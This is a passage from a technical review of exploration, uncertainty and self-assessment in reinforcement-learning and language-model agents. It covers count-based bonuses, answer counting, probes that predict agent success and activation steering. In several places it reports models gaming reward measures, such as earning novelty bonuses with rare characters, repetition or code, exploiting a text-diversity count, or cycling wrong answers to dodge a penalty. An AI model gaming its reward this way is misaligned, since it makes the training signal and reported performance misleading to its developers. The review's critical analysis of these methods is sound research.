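A display that behaves identically in every world doesn't change these probabilities, so the agent earns nothing by watching it. It earns 1 bit immediately by inspecting the alarm. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that an agent seeking information gain does not treat noise as information and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

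Rewarding information gain is safe only if the information is about something permanent. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent is rewarded for information about the current state, each throw gives a reward of $\ln 6$ nats (about 2.6 bits), because the agent didn't know which face would come up. It could go on throwing forever. If the agent is rewarded for information about the die's fixed properties, the reward fades as it learns that the die is fair.

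Viteri and colleagues prove that the total information gain is higher whenever one policy explores strictly better than another, under these conditions:

- The number of possible worlds is finite, and the agent initially gives each of them a probability above zero.
- The numbers of actions and observations are finite.
- The agent adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting.

If one available policy can reproduce every other, the policies that maximise information gain are exactly the ones with this property. This holds even if the agent can't identify its world with certainty.

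The first condition matters because information gain is an average over worlds, while the criterion depends on the worst one. With a hundred equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any single world. Viteri and colleagues prove the same guarantee for some infinite sets of worlds, but it fails for the infinite set in the alarm example. They give "never" a probability of 1/2 and the possible delays 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After 20 silent reports, a playing agent puts the chance of a later ring at about one in a million. Its average uncertainty is then almost zero, but in the worlds where the alarm is still to ring, it is almost certain of the wrong answer. Over unlimited time, every policy gains the same 2 bits, so inspecting and playing score equally on the objective. With any finite horizon or any discounting, inspecting scores higher on information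 gain in this example.

If the alarm could ring only at one of the first ten reports or never, the theorem would apply. A playing agent would know the answer after ten reports, so the two policies would also be equal under the criterion, and a tie would be correct. The criterion does not depend on how long a policy takes, so an agent that learned the same thing a million steps later would also count as equal.

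Discounting can break the guarantee. Suppose one action reveals one bit immediately, and another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after ten steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action is worth 1 and the second is worth $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$, although the second is strictly more informative.

Other measures of belief change can also fail. In an example with four unknown bits, one action reveals all four at once, and another reveals three of them one at a time. The information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the probabilities is 1.875 for the first and 3 for the second, so it favours the action that reveals less, because it adds up the changes from each separate revision of the agent's beliefs.

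Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any finite or infinite set of worlds. It adds up weighted errors over a list of histories to reproduce. They prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. Some worlds don't allow complete exploration under any reward. For example, if the agent can read only one of two unknown bits before the machine stops responding, it can never recover the other.

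## Can language-model agents assess their own knowledge well enough to explore?

Most of the agents so far began with no knowledge of their world, so a record of their visits was also a record of what they could have learned. This is not true of a *language model*, a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge before reinforcement learning, in *pretraining*, by predicting the next token across a vast amount of existing text. It may know the capital of Mongolia without ever having named it during reinforcement learning, and it may have attempted a proof a thousand times without making progress.

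In reinforcement learning for a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token or a call to a tool such as a search engine. Without tools, transitions are predictable, because adding a token to a text gives exactly one new text. But a long text rarely recurs, so nearly every state the agent visits has a visit count of 1.

Rewards are also sparse. A program usually checks only the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The standard algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the right ones more probable. If all eight are wrong, every score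 is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Training can also narrow what the model tries. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics problems. They compared all the answers sampled during training with an equal number from the untrained model. The training samples solved more questions at first but fewer by the end. They also included fewer different answers to the questions they never solved, even though these gave no reward signal, because the narrowing on solved questions had carried over to them.

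Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to restore exploration by measuring what the model has already tried or mastered, and they differ mainly in what they count.

| Method | What it counts | Over what span |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-aware certainty | wrong answers among 16 attempts at a question | the current attempts |
| Count-based rewards | earlier tokens with similar internal representations | all of training |
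| Learned counts for tree search | the same, averaged over a branch | all of training, then fixed |
| Outcome-based bonuses | earlier occurrences of the same final answer | all of training, or the current batch |
| Length rewards | different ten-token stretches of text | one answer |

### Difficulty-aware certainty

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, let the model's success rate decide whether it should explore. The method, called DACE, treats each question as follows:

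1. The model writes 16 answers, and the share of wrong ones is the question's difficulty.
2. Each answer gets a *self-certainty*, the average logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. The method rescales these to between 0 and 1 within the group.
3. If the difficulty is above 0.4, an answer loses up to 0.05 of reward for high self-certainty. If it is below 0.4, the answer gains up to 0.05.

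A question with nine right answers out of 16 therefore counts as hard, and one with ten counts as easy. (The printed formula for self-certainty has a minus sign that would reverse the measure, contrary to the accompanying explanation.)

Self-certainty measures how predictable an answer is to the model that wrote it, which differs from certainty in the sense used so far. A wrong proof made of stock phrases can therefore score highly. The difficulty estimate better measures what the model can do, but it requires an answer key, which the model lacks outside training.

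A toy experiment motivates the switch between exploring and exploiting. An agent picks a number from a bell curve, and training adjusts the curve's centre and width. The reward has two peaks, one of fixed width and one that the experimenters narrowed to make the task harder. On the easiest task, penalising a wide curve gave a final reward of 0.949, compared with 0.755 for rewarding a wide curve and 0.878 for doing neither. Rewarding a wide curve did best on most of the harder tasks, but every agent did badly on them. The best reward was 0.0009 with a peak of width 0.7 and below 0.1 with a peak of width 0.9. The experiment is therefore better evidence for exploiting on easy tasks than for exploring on hard ones.

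With Qwen2.5-7B, DACE raised accuracy from 15.9 to 17.2 percent on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, and from 14.6 to 17.5 percent on the 2024 contest. On MATH-500, which has easier problems, accuracy fell from 82.1 to 81.9 percent. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2025 gain is less than half a problem. Three rival methods scored between 22 and 25 percent on the 2024 contest, according to their own papers.

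Varying the threshold tests whether switching matters. Averaged over four benchmarks, the default threshold of 0.4 gave 46.9 percent, while treating every question as hard gave 46.7 and treating every question as easy gave 45.4. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 46.3 and 47.6. These figures show no clear pattern, so the advantage of switching over constant exploration could well be chance. Constant exploration did, however, make the answers three times as long.

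### Counting internal representations

In *Count Counts*, Zhang and colleagues reward answers that pass through unfamiliar states. They attach a coin-flipping network to a second copy of the language model. The network's output approximates one over a visit count. Its input is the copy's internal representation at each token, so two different sentences can share a count if the copy represents them similarly.

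The method, called MERCI, starts from the uncertainty Bellman equation. Since the transitions are known, the large term for uncertain transitions disappears and only uncertainty about rewards remains. The variances add up along the answer, and the bonus should be the square root of their total.

The actual bonus departs from this theory in two ways. First, only the final answer earns a reward, so the reward for a token in the middle is not uncertain, and novelty is only a stand-in for uncertainty. Second, the formula averages over tokens instead of adding them up, so an answer with twice as many equally novel tokens gets the same bonus, although the theory would make it 1.41 times as large.

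Without filtering, the model can earn the bonus with rare characters, pointless repetition or blocks of code, much as a curious agent earns one from a noisy television. MERCI therefore keeps only the 30 percent of tokens with the highest readings, drops isolated ones, and removes code and other irrelevant text. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5 percent with GRPO to 42.2 percent with the full method. Accuracy fell to 38.9 percent without the step that removes irrelevant text, but only to 41.9 percent when the method added standard deviations instead of variances, so the filter mattered far more than following the theory of how uncertainty accumulates.

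The bonus is capped so that it doesn't overwhelm the reward. It can raise a right answer's score by at most half and shrink a wrong answer's penalty by at most half. In the group with two right answers out of eight, a right answer's score can rise from 1.73 to 2.60, and a wrong one's from −0.58 to −0.29. When all eight answers are wrong, every score is 0, and so is the cap. By the published formula, the bonus then has no effect, even though the model has no other signal to learn from on those questions. DACE has no such cap. If GRPO standardises DACE's combined reward in the usual way, differences as small as 0.05 are scaled up to full-sized scores when every answer is wrong.

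### Sharing counts between branches of a search

Monte Carlo tree search gives each branch a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. For a language model, a branch is a stretch of text, so different branches can express the same idea in different words. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real search that had explored one branch eight times and two new branches once each. Ordinary tree search gave the two new branches the same count, although one repeated the first branch's substitution in other words and the other used a different identity.

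They prove that, in a simplified problem with one choice per round, an agent with a separate count for each wording loses $m$ times as much reward in the long run as one that shares counts across wordings, if each inferior strategy has $m$ equally good wordings. Ruling out an option that is worse by $\Delta$ takes about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ tries over $T$ rounds. With $\Delta = 0.5$ and $T = 1{,}000$, that is about 55 tries for one wording and 276 for five. A similar result holds for search trees.

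The theorem assumes that the grouping is correct and that the best strategy has only one wording. If a network grouped a sound derivation with a similar but flawed one, failures of the flawed derivation would reduce the bonus for the sound one.

Their method adds a coin-flipping output to the language model's internal representations. It averages the readings over the least familiar 30 percent of a branch's tokens, again ignoring isolated tokens, and uses the reciprocal of that average as the branch's count. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics contests, where the models could also use tools.

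| Training and search | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counts in both | 27.8 | 62.1 |
| Learned counts in training, ordinary counts in the final search | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Learned counts in both | 32.8 | 66.5 |

On seven question-answering benchmarks that require looking up documents, using learned counts in both stages raised scores by 2.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.7 points with Llama 3.2 3B. In the same experiments, MERCI, retested on the mathematics contests without tree search, improved on its baseline by 1.9 points with both models. A simpler bonus for varied token choices gained 2.3 points with Qwen and 1.4 points with Llama.

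The counts are only loosely related to strategies. The closeness of two branches' counts had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with the branches' similarity in meaning. After 16 updates on one branch, counts rose by 5.5 percent on other branches with the same strategy and fell by 3.2 percent on branches with a different strategy. The direction is right, but a count truly shared by branches with the same strategy would rise by 16, which is 5.5 percent only if the count was already about 290.

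The counting network no longer learns during the final search, so a branch's count stays the same no matter how often the search returns to it. The theorem applies to counts that grow with each visit, so it does not explain the gain at this stage. The fixed counts seem to work more like a preference for ideas that were rare in training.

### Counting final answers

A question may have endless possible derivations but few possible answers. In the tests by Song and colleagues, the untrained models produced fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with a large number of samples. An agent can count these exactly, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The bonus for giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is

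$$b(x,a) = \min\Big\{1, \sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\Big\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given that answer during training. To stop the model from earning the bonus by tacking a new answer onto old reasoning, the update changes only the probabilities of the reasoning, not of the answer itself.

This bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not consistently improve their test scores. This is probably because the checker always gives the same answer the same result, so one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong. The bonus is still 0.71 for the second attempt and 0.5 for the fourth. Subtracting a constant of 0.5 partly fixes this by making the bonus positive for an answer's first three occurrences and negative after its fourth. With this change, test scores improved consistently across both models and three runs of each experiment.

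A model could maximise this bonus by giving the same rare answer to a question 16 times in a row, so Song and colleagues also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the current batch. In batches of eight, this penalty raised the average number of different answers to unsolved questions from 4.8 to 5.4, compared with 4.9 for the bonus based on the whole history. However, a model could avoid the penalty forever by cycling through the same set of wrong answers in every batch.

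Counting answers ignores how the model reached them. Song and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which many derivations lead to a few answers, and prove that counting answers makes the difficulty of learning depend only on the number of answers. The result holds only if training on one derivation also changes the probability of others with the same answer. Otherwise, learning can be as hard as trying every derivation.

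### Counting stretches of text

In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure exploration within a single answer, where a model can try an idea, check it and turn to another. They count the different ten-token sequences in the answer. A 1,000-token answer that just repeats one 50-token passage has only about 50 different sequences.

The count can't exceed the answer's length, and long answers are rare. If the chance of stopping is at least $\varepsilon$ at every token, the probability of reaching $L$ tokens is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.03 percent for 8,000.

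Rewarding the count directly led the model to exploit the measure, so Wang and colleagues reward length instead. A wrong answer loses reward in proportion to how far it falls short of a target length, which is somewhat longer than the untrained model's answer to the same question. A shortfall of 3,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.1. Correct answers lose nothing for being short, and a separate penalty applies when a stretch of text repeats more than ten times.

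With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.4 to 53.8 percent. On three benchmarks from other fields, the results table gives a rise from 66.1 to 67.6 percent, but the paper's text gives 62.7 to 67.1. The gains are hard to attribute to exploration because the trained model also uses more computation on each question, and answer length was almost perfectly correlated with the count (above 0.96). The count also covers only the current answer and treats a rewording as new, so it is a poor measure of what the model knows.

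### Judging its own competence

The training methods above need a checker or a record of earlier attempts, but a deployed agent has to judge for itself whether a task is within its abilities. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites a May 2025 study by Kale and Nadadur in which even the best models misjudged this in more than a fifth of cases.

KnowRL tries to improve such judgements without outside supervision. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself and judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A model that misjudges itself in the same way every time therefore earns the full reward. The published settings also set the *temperature* for these judgements to 0, so the model always chooses its most probable token. Eight judgements of the same task should then be almost identical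 and the reward nearly constant, which makes it unclear what drove the improvement.

Kale and Dhami had the model invent a task and then assess it separately, and measured how often its verdicts at the two steps agreed. Over 30 rounds of training, agreement rose from 33.6 to 43.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2 to 48.3 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. The reported 28 percent gain is Llama's increase relative to its starting rate. All four figures are below the 50 percent that random yes-or-no verdicts would give, so they are hard to interpret as a rate of self-knowledge.

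A second test used an existing set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The F1 score, which is high only if the model flags most of the items it should and few others, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen. This is better evidence because the labels did not come from the models.

The models' examples of infeasible tasks show how vague "infeasible" can be. Llama's example was establishing the exact cause of the Permian extinction with irrefutable evidence, which nobody can do. Qwen's was extracting social security numbers from customers' emails, which it should refuse to do whether or not it can. Neither example reflects a gap in the model's knowledge that more experience could fill.

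In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) train an agent to learn from experience to predict its own success. One version extends Dreamer-v3, which has no language model and practises inside a learned model of its world. They add an output of five probabilities that indicate how soon the agent will complete the task, in fifths of the maximum episode length. Five ones mean success in the first fifth, and five zeros mean failure.

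The agent then uses these predictions to act. It shifts its internal state $s$ in the direction that raises the predicted chance of success, and its policy chooses an action from the shifted state:

$$s \leftarrow s + \beta\,\nabla_s \sum_{i=1}^{5}\psi_i(s)$$

Here $\psi_i$ are the five probabilities and $\beta$ sets the size of the shift. Valiente and Pilly report that this agent did significantly better than ordinary Dreamer-v3 on simulated robot-arm tasks unlike those in its earlier training. They also report that a version with a language model did better on unfamiliar household tasks in a text world than agents that rely on prompts alone.

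They argue that an agent seeking reward gets stuck when no reward arrives, while one seeking competence keeps trying new strategies. But a predicted success rate is a kind of value estimate, and like the others, it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A prediction of 0.2 could come from a hundred attempts at this task or from a guess based on different tasks, and the five probabilities do not distinguish the two. The agent also searches for states that its own predictor rates highly, so it may find ones the predictor overrates instead of a route to success.

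### Recognising what it has not seen

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests exploration directly. An agent starts at a random position in three connected rooms that contain twelve objects. It knows the objects' names and the number of rooms, but not the layout. It can turn, walk to an object in view and look at what is in front of it, and it can stop at any time within a limit of 20 steps. Afterwards it answers questions about the layout, such as the direction from one object to another. In a second condition, the agent only reads the record of a scripted explorer, which separates skill at exploring from skill at reasoning about the observations.

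The experimenters also marked points on a plan and asked the agent which lay in areas it had not yet observed. The table gives the F1 scores for this task next to accuracy on the layout questions, for two models from late 2025.

| Model and world | Accuracy, own exploration | Accuracy, scripted exploration | Recognising unseen places (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.0 | 90.4 | 64.5 |
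| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.5 | 86.5 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 46.0 | 57.1 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 57.3 | 60.5 | 70.2 |

In both worlds, GPT-5.2 was worse than Gemini 3 Pro at recognising unseen places and lost more accuracy when it had to explore for itself. This is consistent with poor self-assessment leading to poor exploration, although a comparison of two models can't establish it. GPT-5.2 gathered information quickly at first but often stopped too early. It also tended to rush to each new door before it had finished exploring the current room, whereas Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all round before moving on.

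The models took enough steps to explore well. A simple script that looks in every direction at each stop needed about nine steps, fewer than any of the models used. When GPT-5.2 read that script's record in the text world, it scored 83.9, compared with 72.0 from its own 11.4 steps. Three people who tried a few of the scenes took about ten steps and scored 96.4 with images and 86.7 with text.

Larger worlds made exploration harder for GPT-5.2. In the text world, its loss from exploring by itself grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four. Gemini's loss in the text world shrank from 6.1 to 3.5 points, although Zhang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with the size of the world.

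GPT-5.2 did not always keep track of objects it had already seen. At each step, the experimenters asked it for a map of everything seen so far. Its estimate of a known object's position was at least as good as on the previous step only 56 percent of the time with images and 68 percent with text.

In a final test, the experimenters secretly moved or turned some objects and let the agents explore again. The models, especially those working from images, often kept the old positions on their maps even after looking straight at the new ones.

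## Can people read and check an agent's assessment of itself?

An agent's uncertainty about an action may be a single number, such as 0.21. The agent can use that number to choose between actions, but a person deciding whether to let it act also needs to know where the uncertainty comes from. If it comes from an opponent's random moves, more training will not reduce it. If it comes from something the agent can't see, a better sensor might. The person also needs evidence that the number is high when the agent is likely to fail. Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out, since even the best language models often misjudge their own abilities.

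### What the interaction history reveals

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to help people judge an agent from records it can easily keep, such as how often it visited each state and what it did there. Rarely visited states may point to inexperience. To find states where the agent is unsure what to do, they measure how evenly it spreads its actions:

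$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agent took action $a$, and $N$ is the number of actions. In a game with four moves, an agent that took each move on 25 of 100 visits has an evenness of 1. If it took one move 97 times and each of the others once, its evenness is 0.12. If it took two moves 50 times each and never tried the others, its evenness is 0.5.

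The agent that alternates between two moves may have learned that both lead to the goal equally fast, so an even spread can mean indifference rather than ignorance. It can also come from a setting that makes the agent choose at random. Conversely, the agent stuck at the downstream end of RiverSwim has an evenness of 0, so it is wrongly classed as certain. Evenness describes how settled the agent's behaviour is, and visit counts help to interpret it. An even spread over ten visits suggests inexperience, while one over 10,000 visits more likely means that the moves are about equally good.

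Sequeira and Gervasio tested whether such measures help people, using the video game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They trained three agents. One had a well-tuned range of vision, one saw cars from so far away that it often waited until time ran out, and one had such a large penalty for drowning that it never jumped onto the logs. Sequeira and Gervasio used the measures to select moments of play for short video clips. Then 77 people, who believed that the players were human, watched the clips and judged each player's strengths and weaknesses.

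One question was where each player spent its time. The table shows how far the answers were from the truth, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

| Clips shown | Well-tuned agent | Far-sighted agent | Water-fearing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain moments only | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Uncertain moments only | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Half of each | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

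Clips of uncertain moments gave people an almost perfect picture of the far-sighted agent but a poor one of the well-tuned agent. No single measure worked for every agent and question. Showing people one clip of each kind did not help, and it left them the least confident in their answers.

People's ratings of overall ability were furthest from the truth for the water-fearing agent, at 0.98 or 0.99 whichever clips they saw. A figure this high was almost inevitable because the agent lost all three lives on the first level in every test game. Its true scores therefore had no spread, and any variation in people's ratings counted as near-total disagreement. Better evidence of failure is that people thought the agent needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was the logs.

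The study tested whether the clips conveyed how well an agent plays, but it did not test whether the agent lacked knowledge in the "uncertain" moments. *IxDRL* (2023), a later toolkit for agents that use neural networks, measures confidence, familiarity and randomness separately, which makes it easier to tell whether an agent is indifferent between actions or lacks experience.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

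Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, go further and trace an agent's uncertainty to particular parts of what it observes. Their method, published in November 2026, hides some features of an observation, such as cells of a tic-tac-toe board, and asks how uncertain the return $G$ of an action then is. If $o_C$ is the visible part and $O$ the complete observation, the variance splits in two:

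$$\mathrm{Var}(G\mid o_C) = \mathrm{Var}\big(Q(O)\mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid O)\mid o_C\big]$$

The first term is *observational* uncertainty, which exists only because features are hidden. The second is *inherent* uncertainty, which remains even when the agent sees every feature.

Suppose the hidden cells have two equally likely arrangements. An action wins with probability 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other. A win is worth 1 and any other result 0. The overall chance of winning is 0.7, so the total variance is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Each of the two chances is 0.2 from their average, so the observational part is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The inherent part is the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 0.17. If uncovering the cells reveals the second arrangement, the variance rises to 0.25, so extra information can leave an agent less certain about the outcome.

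To divide the credit among features, Farhadyar and colleagues use *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. Suppose observational uncertainty is 0.10 with two cells hidden, 0.04 with only cell A visible, 0.08 with only cell B visible, and 0 with both visible. If A is revealed first, it removes 0.06 and B removes 0.04. If B is revealed first, it removes 0.02 and A removes 0.08. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.07 for A and 0.03 for B, which add up to the full 0.10.

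The calculation needs a prediction for every subset of visible features, which means 512 subsets for the nine cells of tic-tac-toe. An ordinary agent has never trained on partly hidden boards, so the usual approach trains a separate *surrogate* network to imitate it, and the explanation then describes the surrogate. EXPOSURE trains the agent itself on boards with random cells hidden. It has three parts:

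1. An *encoder* turns the visible cells into a belief, which is a probability distribution over an internal summary of the whole board. Training pushes the belief from a partly hidden board towards the belief from the full one.
2. A value network predicts the mean and the variance of the return from that belief. The average predicted variance is the inherent part.
3. A *decoder* fills in the hidden cells in several plausible ways. The variance of the value estimates across the completed boards is the observational part.

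The agent chooses its moves from the full board, using the same network that produces the explanations. The decoder also shows how uncertain the agent is about the hidden cells. This can differ from observational uncertainty, because a cell may be hard to guess but not affect the result.

Tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board with three mines are small enough to compute exact Shapley values. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the cells agreed with the exact ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two comparison methods are a surrogate and an agent that trains on hidden cells but has no separate belief.

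| Test | Part explained | EXPOSURE | Agent without a belief | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | observational | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | inherent | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | observational | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | inherent | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Minesweeper | inherent | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

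In Minesweeper, EXPOSURE also ranked cells best for the observational part. It won 75.5 percent of games, compared with 49.5 percent for a rival and 87.9 percent for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, it played about as well as its rivals.

The "exact" values start from each agent's own predictions for complete boards. A high score therefore means the explanation is faithful to the network, even where the network is wrong about the game. Farhadyar and colleagues add that agreement in ranking does not establish calibration.

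They also state that the method leaves out epistemic uncertainty, so if the network wrongly predicts a small variance for an unfamiliar board, EXPOSURE will divide that variance among the cells as usual. In Minesweeper, the positions of the mines count as "inherent" uncertainty because the board doesn't display them, although the agent reduces that uncertainty with every safe cell it opens.

### Predicting success from internal states

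Language-model agents are too large for exact calculations of this kind. Researchers can instead train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts something from a network's internal activations. In September 2026, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla built one to predict whether a coding agent would complete its task (*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*).

They used three open models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 and 7 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion. Each attempted about 200 tasks in Bash (a command-line language), 1,000 in the database language SQL and 970 in Python, with at most ten turns per task. The probe works as follows:

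1. At the end of each action, it records the activations of the model's final layer. It skips the final "submit" command, so that it can't simply learn to recognise that command.
2. It averages these activations over the episode and compresses the average to 64 numbers.
3. A logistic regression turns the 64 numbers into a score, and a further adjustment turns the score into a probability of success.

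To keep the test fair, Mammen and colleagues split the episodes into five parts. They fitted everything, including the compression and the final adjustment, on four parts and predicted the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so the prediction for each episode came from a probe that had not been fitted on that episode.

The probe was compared with the average probability the model gave to its own tokens, with a set of 48 features describing how those probabilities changed over the episode, and with a second internal method that tracks how far the activations move from step to step. The table shows two of the nine combinations of model and task, both with DeepSeek. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates when the predictions are sorted into ten bands, so lower is better.

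| Signal | Python: AUROC | Python: calibration error | Bash: AUROC | Bash: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.520 | 0.002 | 0.482 | 0.006 |
| Changes in token probability | 0.645 | 0.038 | 0.698 | 0.075 |
| Movement of activations | 0.670 | 0.037 | 0.727 | 0.093 |
| Probe on actions | 0.784 | 0.040 | 0.650 | 0.042 |

The probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations, all except Bash on DeepSeek, but the lowest calibration error in only two. The average token probability often looks better calibrated because it hardly distinguishes between episodes. DeepSeek solved 35.6 percent of the Python tasks, so a forecaster that always answered "35.6 percent" would have a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. The *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), penalises such a forecaster. That forecaster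 would score 0.229, almost the same as the token probability's 0.230, while the probe scored 0.179.

Each prediction uses the average over a whole episode, so the experiment tests judgments made after an attempt has ended. Earlier warnings seem possible in some settings. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on two models playing a text-based crafting game predicted failure after one round with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. For another model, on a simulated shopping site, the early AUROC was close to chance.

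A probe that succeeds so early may mostly be recognising hard tasks, since the agent has hardly begun. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets up a stricter test, which keeps all runs of a task in the same part of the data and compares the probe with a baseline that uses only how long the run has lasted.

People can act on such a signal even if the agent does not, but false alarms can hurt performance. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that uncertainty measures detected failed runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But intervening at a random step of a run that was going to succeed lowered the score by up to 0.14 on average with one model and 0.32 with the other.

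### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about success, but not that the agent uses this information to decide what to do or where to explore. The probe learned to extract it using labels that the agent never had. To test whether the agent uses it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes. The usual method, *activation steering*, adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.

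Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b in a text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. From activations late in the model's reasoning, they could predict how strongly it favoured one move over the others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 from the length of the reasoning alone. But adding a vector associated with a particular move to the activations produced that move in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same as a random vector of equal size. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that recommended the model's second choice switched its preferred move in 62.5 percent of cases, even when it had been at least 95 percent sure.

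Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information in ways these edits didn't affect. The edits were also meant to change which move the model chose, whereas the prediction was about how settled that choice was.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in a medical task. A probe separated urgent from routine patient cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model flagged only 65 of 144 urgent ones. The best of four intervention methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made 4 correct answers wrong. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most of the urgent cases were written by a physician and most of the routine ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised where a case came from would already score about 0.83.

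In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering its activations from low towards high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5 to 7.0 percent, and accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. This is good evidence that the steered signal affects the decision. But the steering vector came from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it partly encodes the choice it was meant to influence. Deciding whether to answer is also different from deciding what to investigate.

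The closest test of exploration is in an older paper, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare's *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024). They had the model Mixtral choose repeatedly between two buttons with noisy rewards. It soon settled on one button, even when both gave the same average reward. They recorded its activations before each choice and averaged them, giving more weight to moments when its choices were spread more evenly. Adding the resulting vector made the model switch buttons more, and its written reasoning began to use words such as "variance" and "uncertainty". A shuffled copy of the vector had no effect. The vector also worked when the task described slot machines instead of buttons.

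The weights in that average are entropies, which Sequeira and Gervasio divide by $\ln N$ to measure evenness, so the vector may represent indecision and not a lack of knowledge. With two buttons, the difference is hard to detect, because any extra switching gives the agent more information about the button it has neglected. With twenty buttons, the agent would also have to work out which ones it knew least about, and a vector that only made it less decisive would not help with that.
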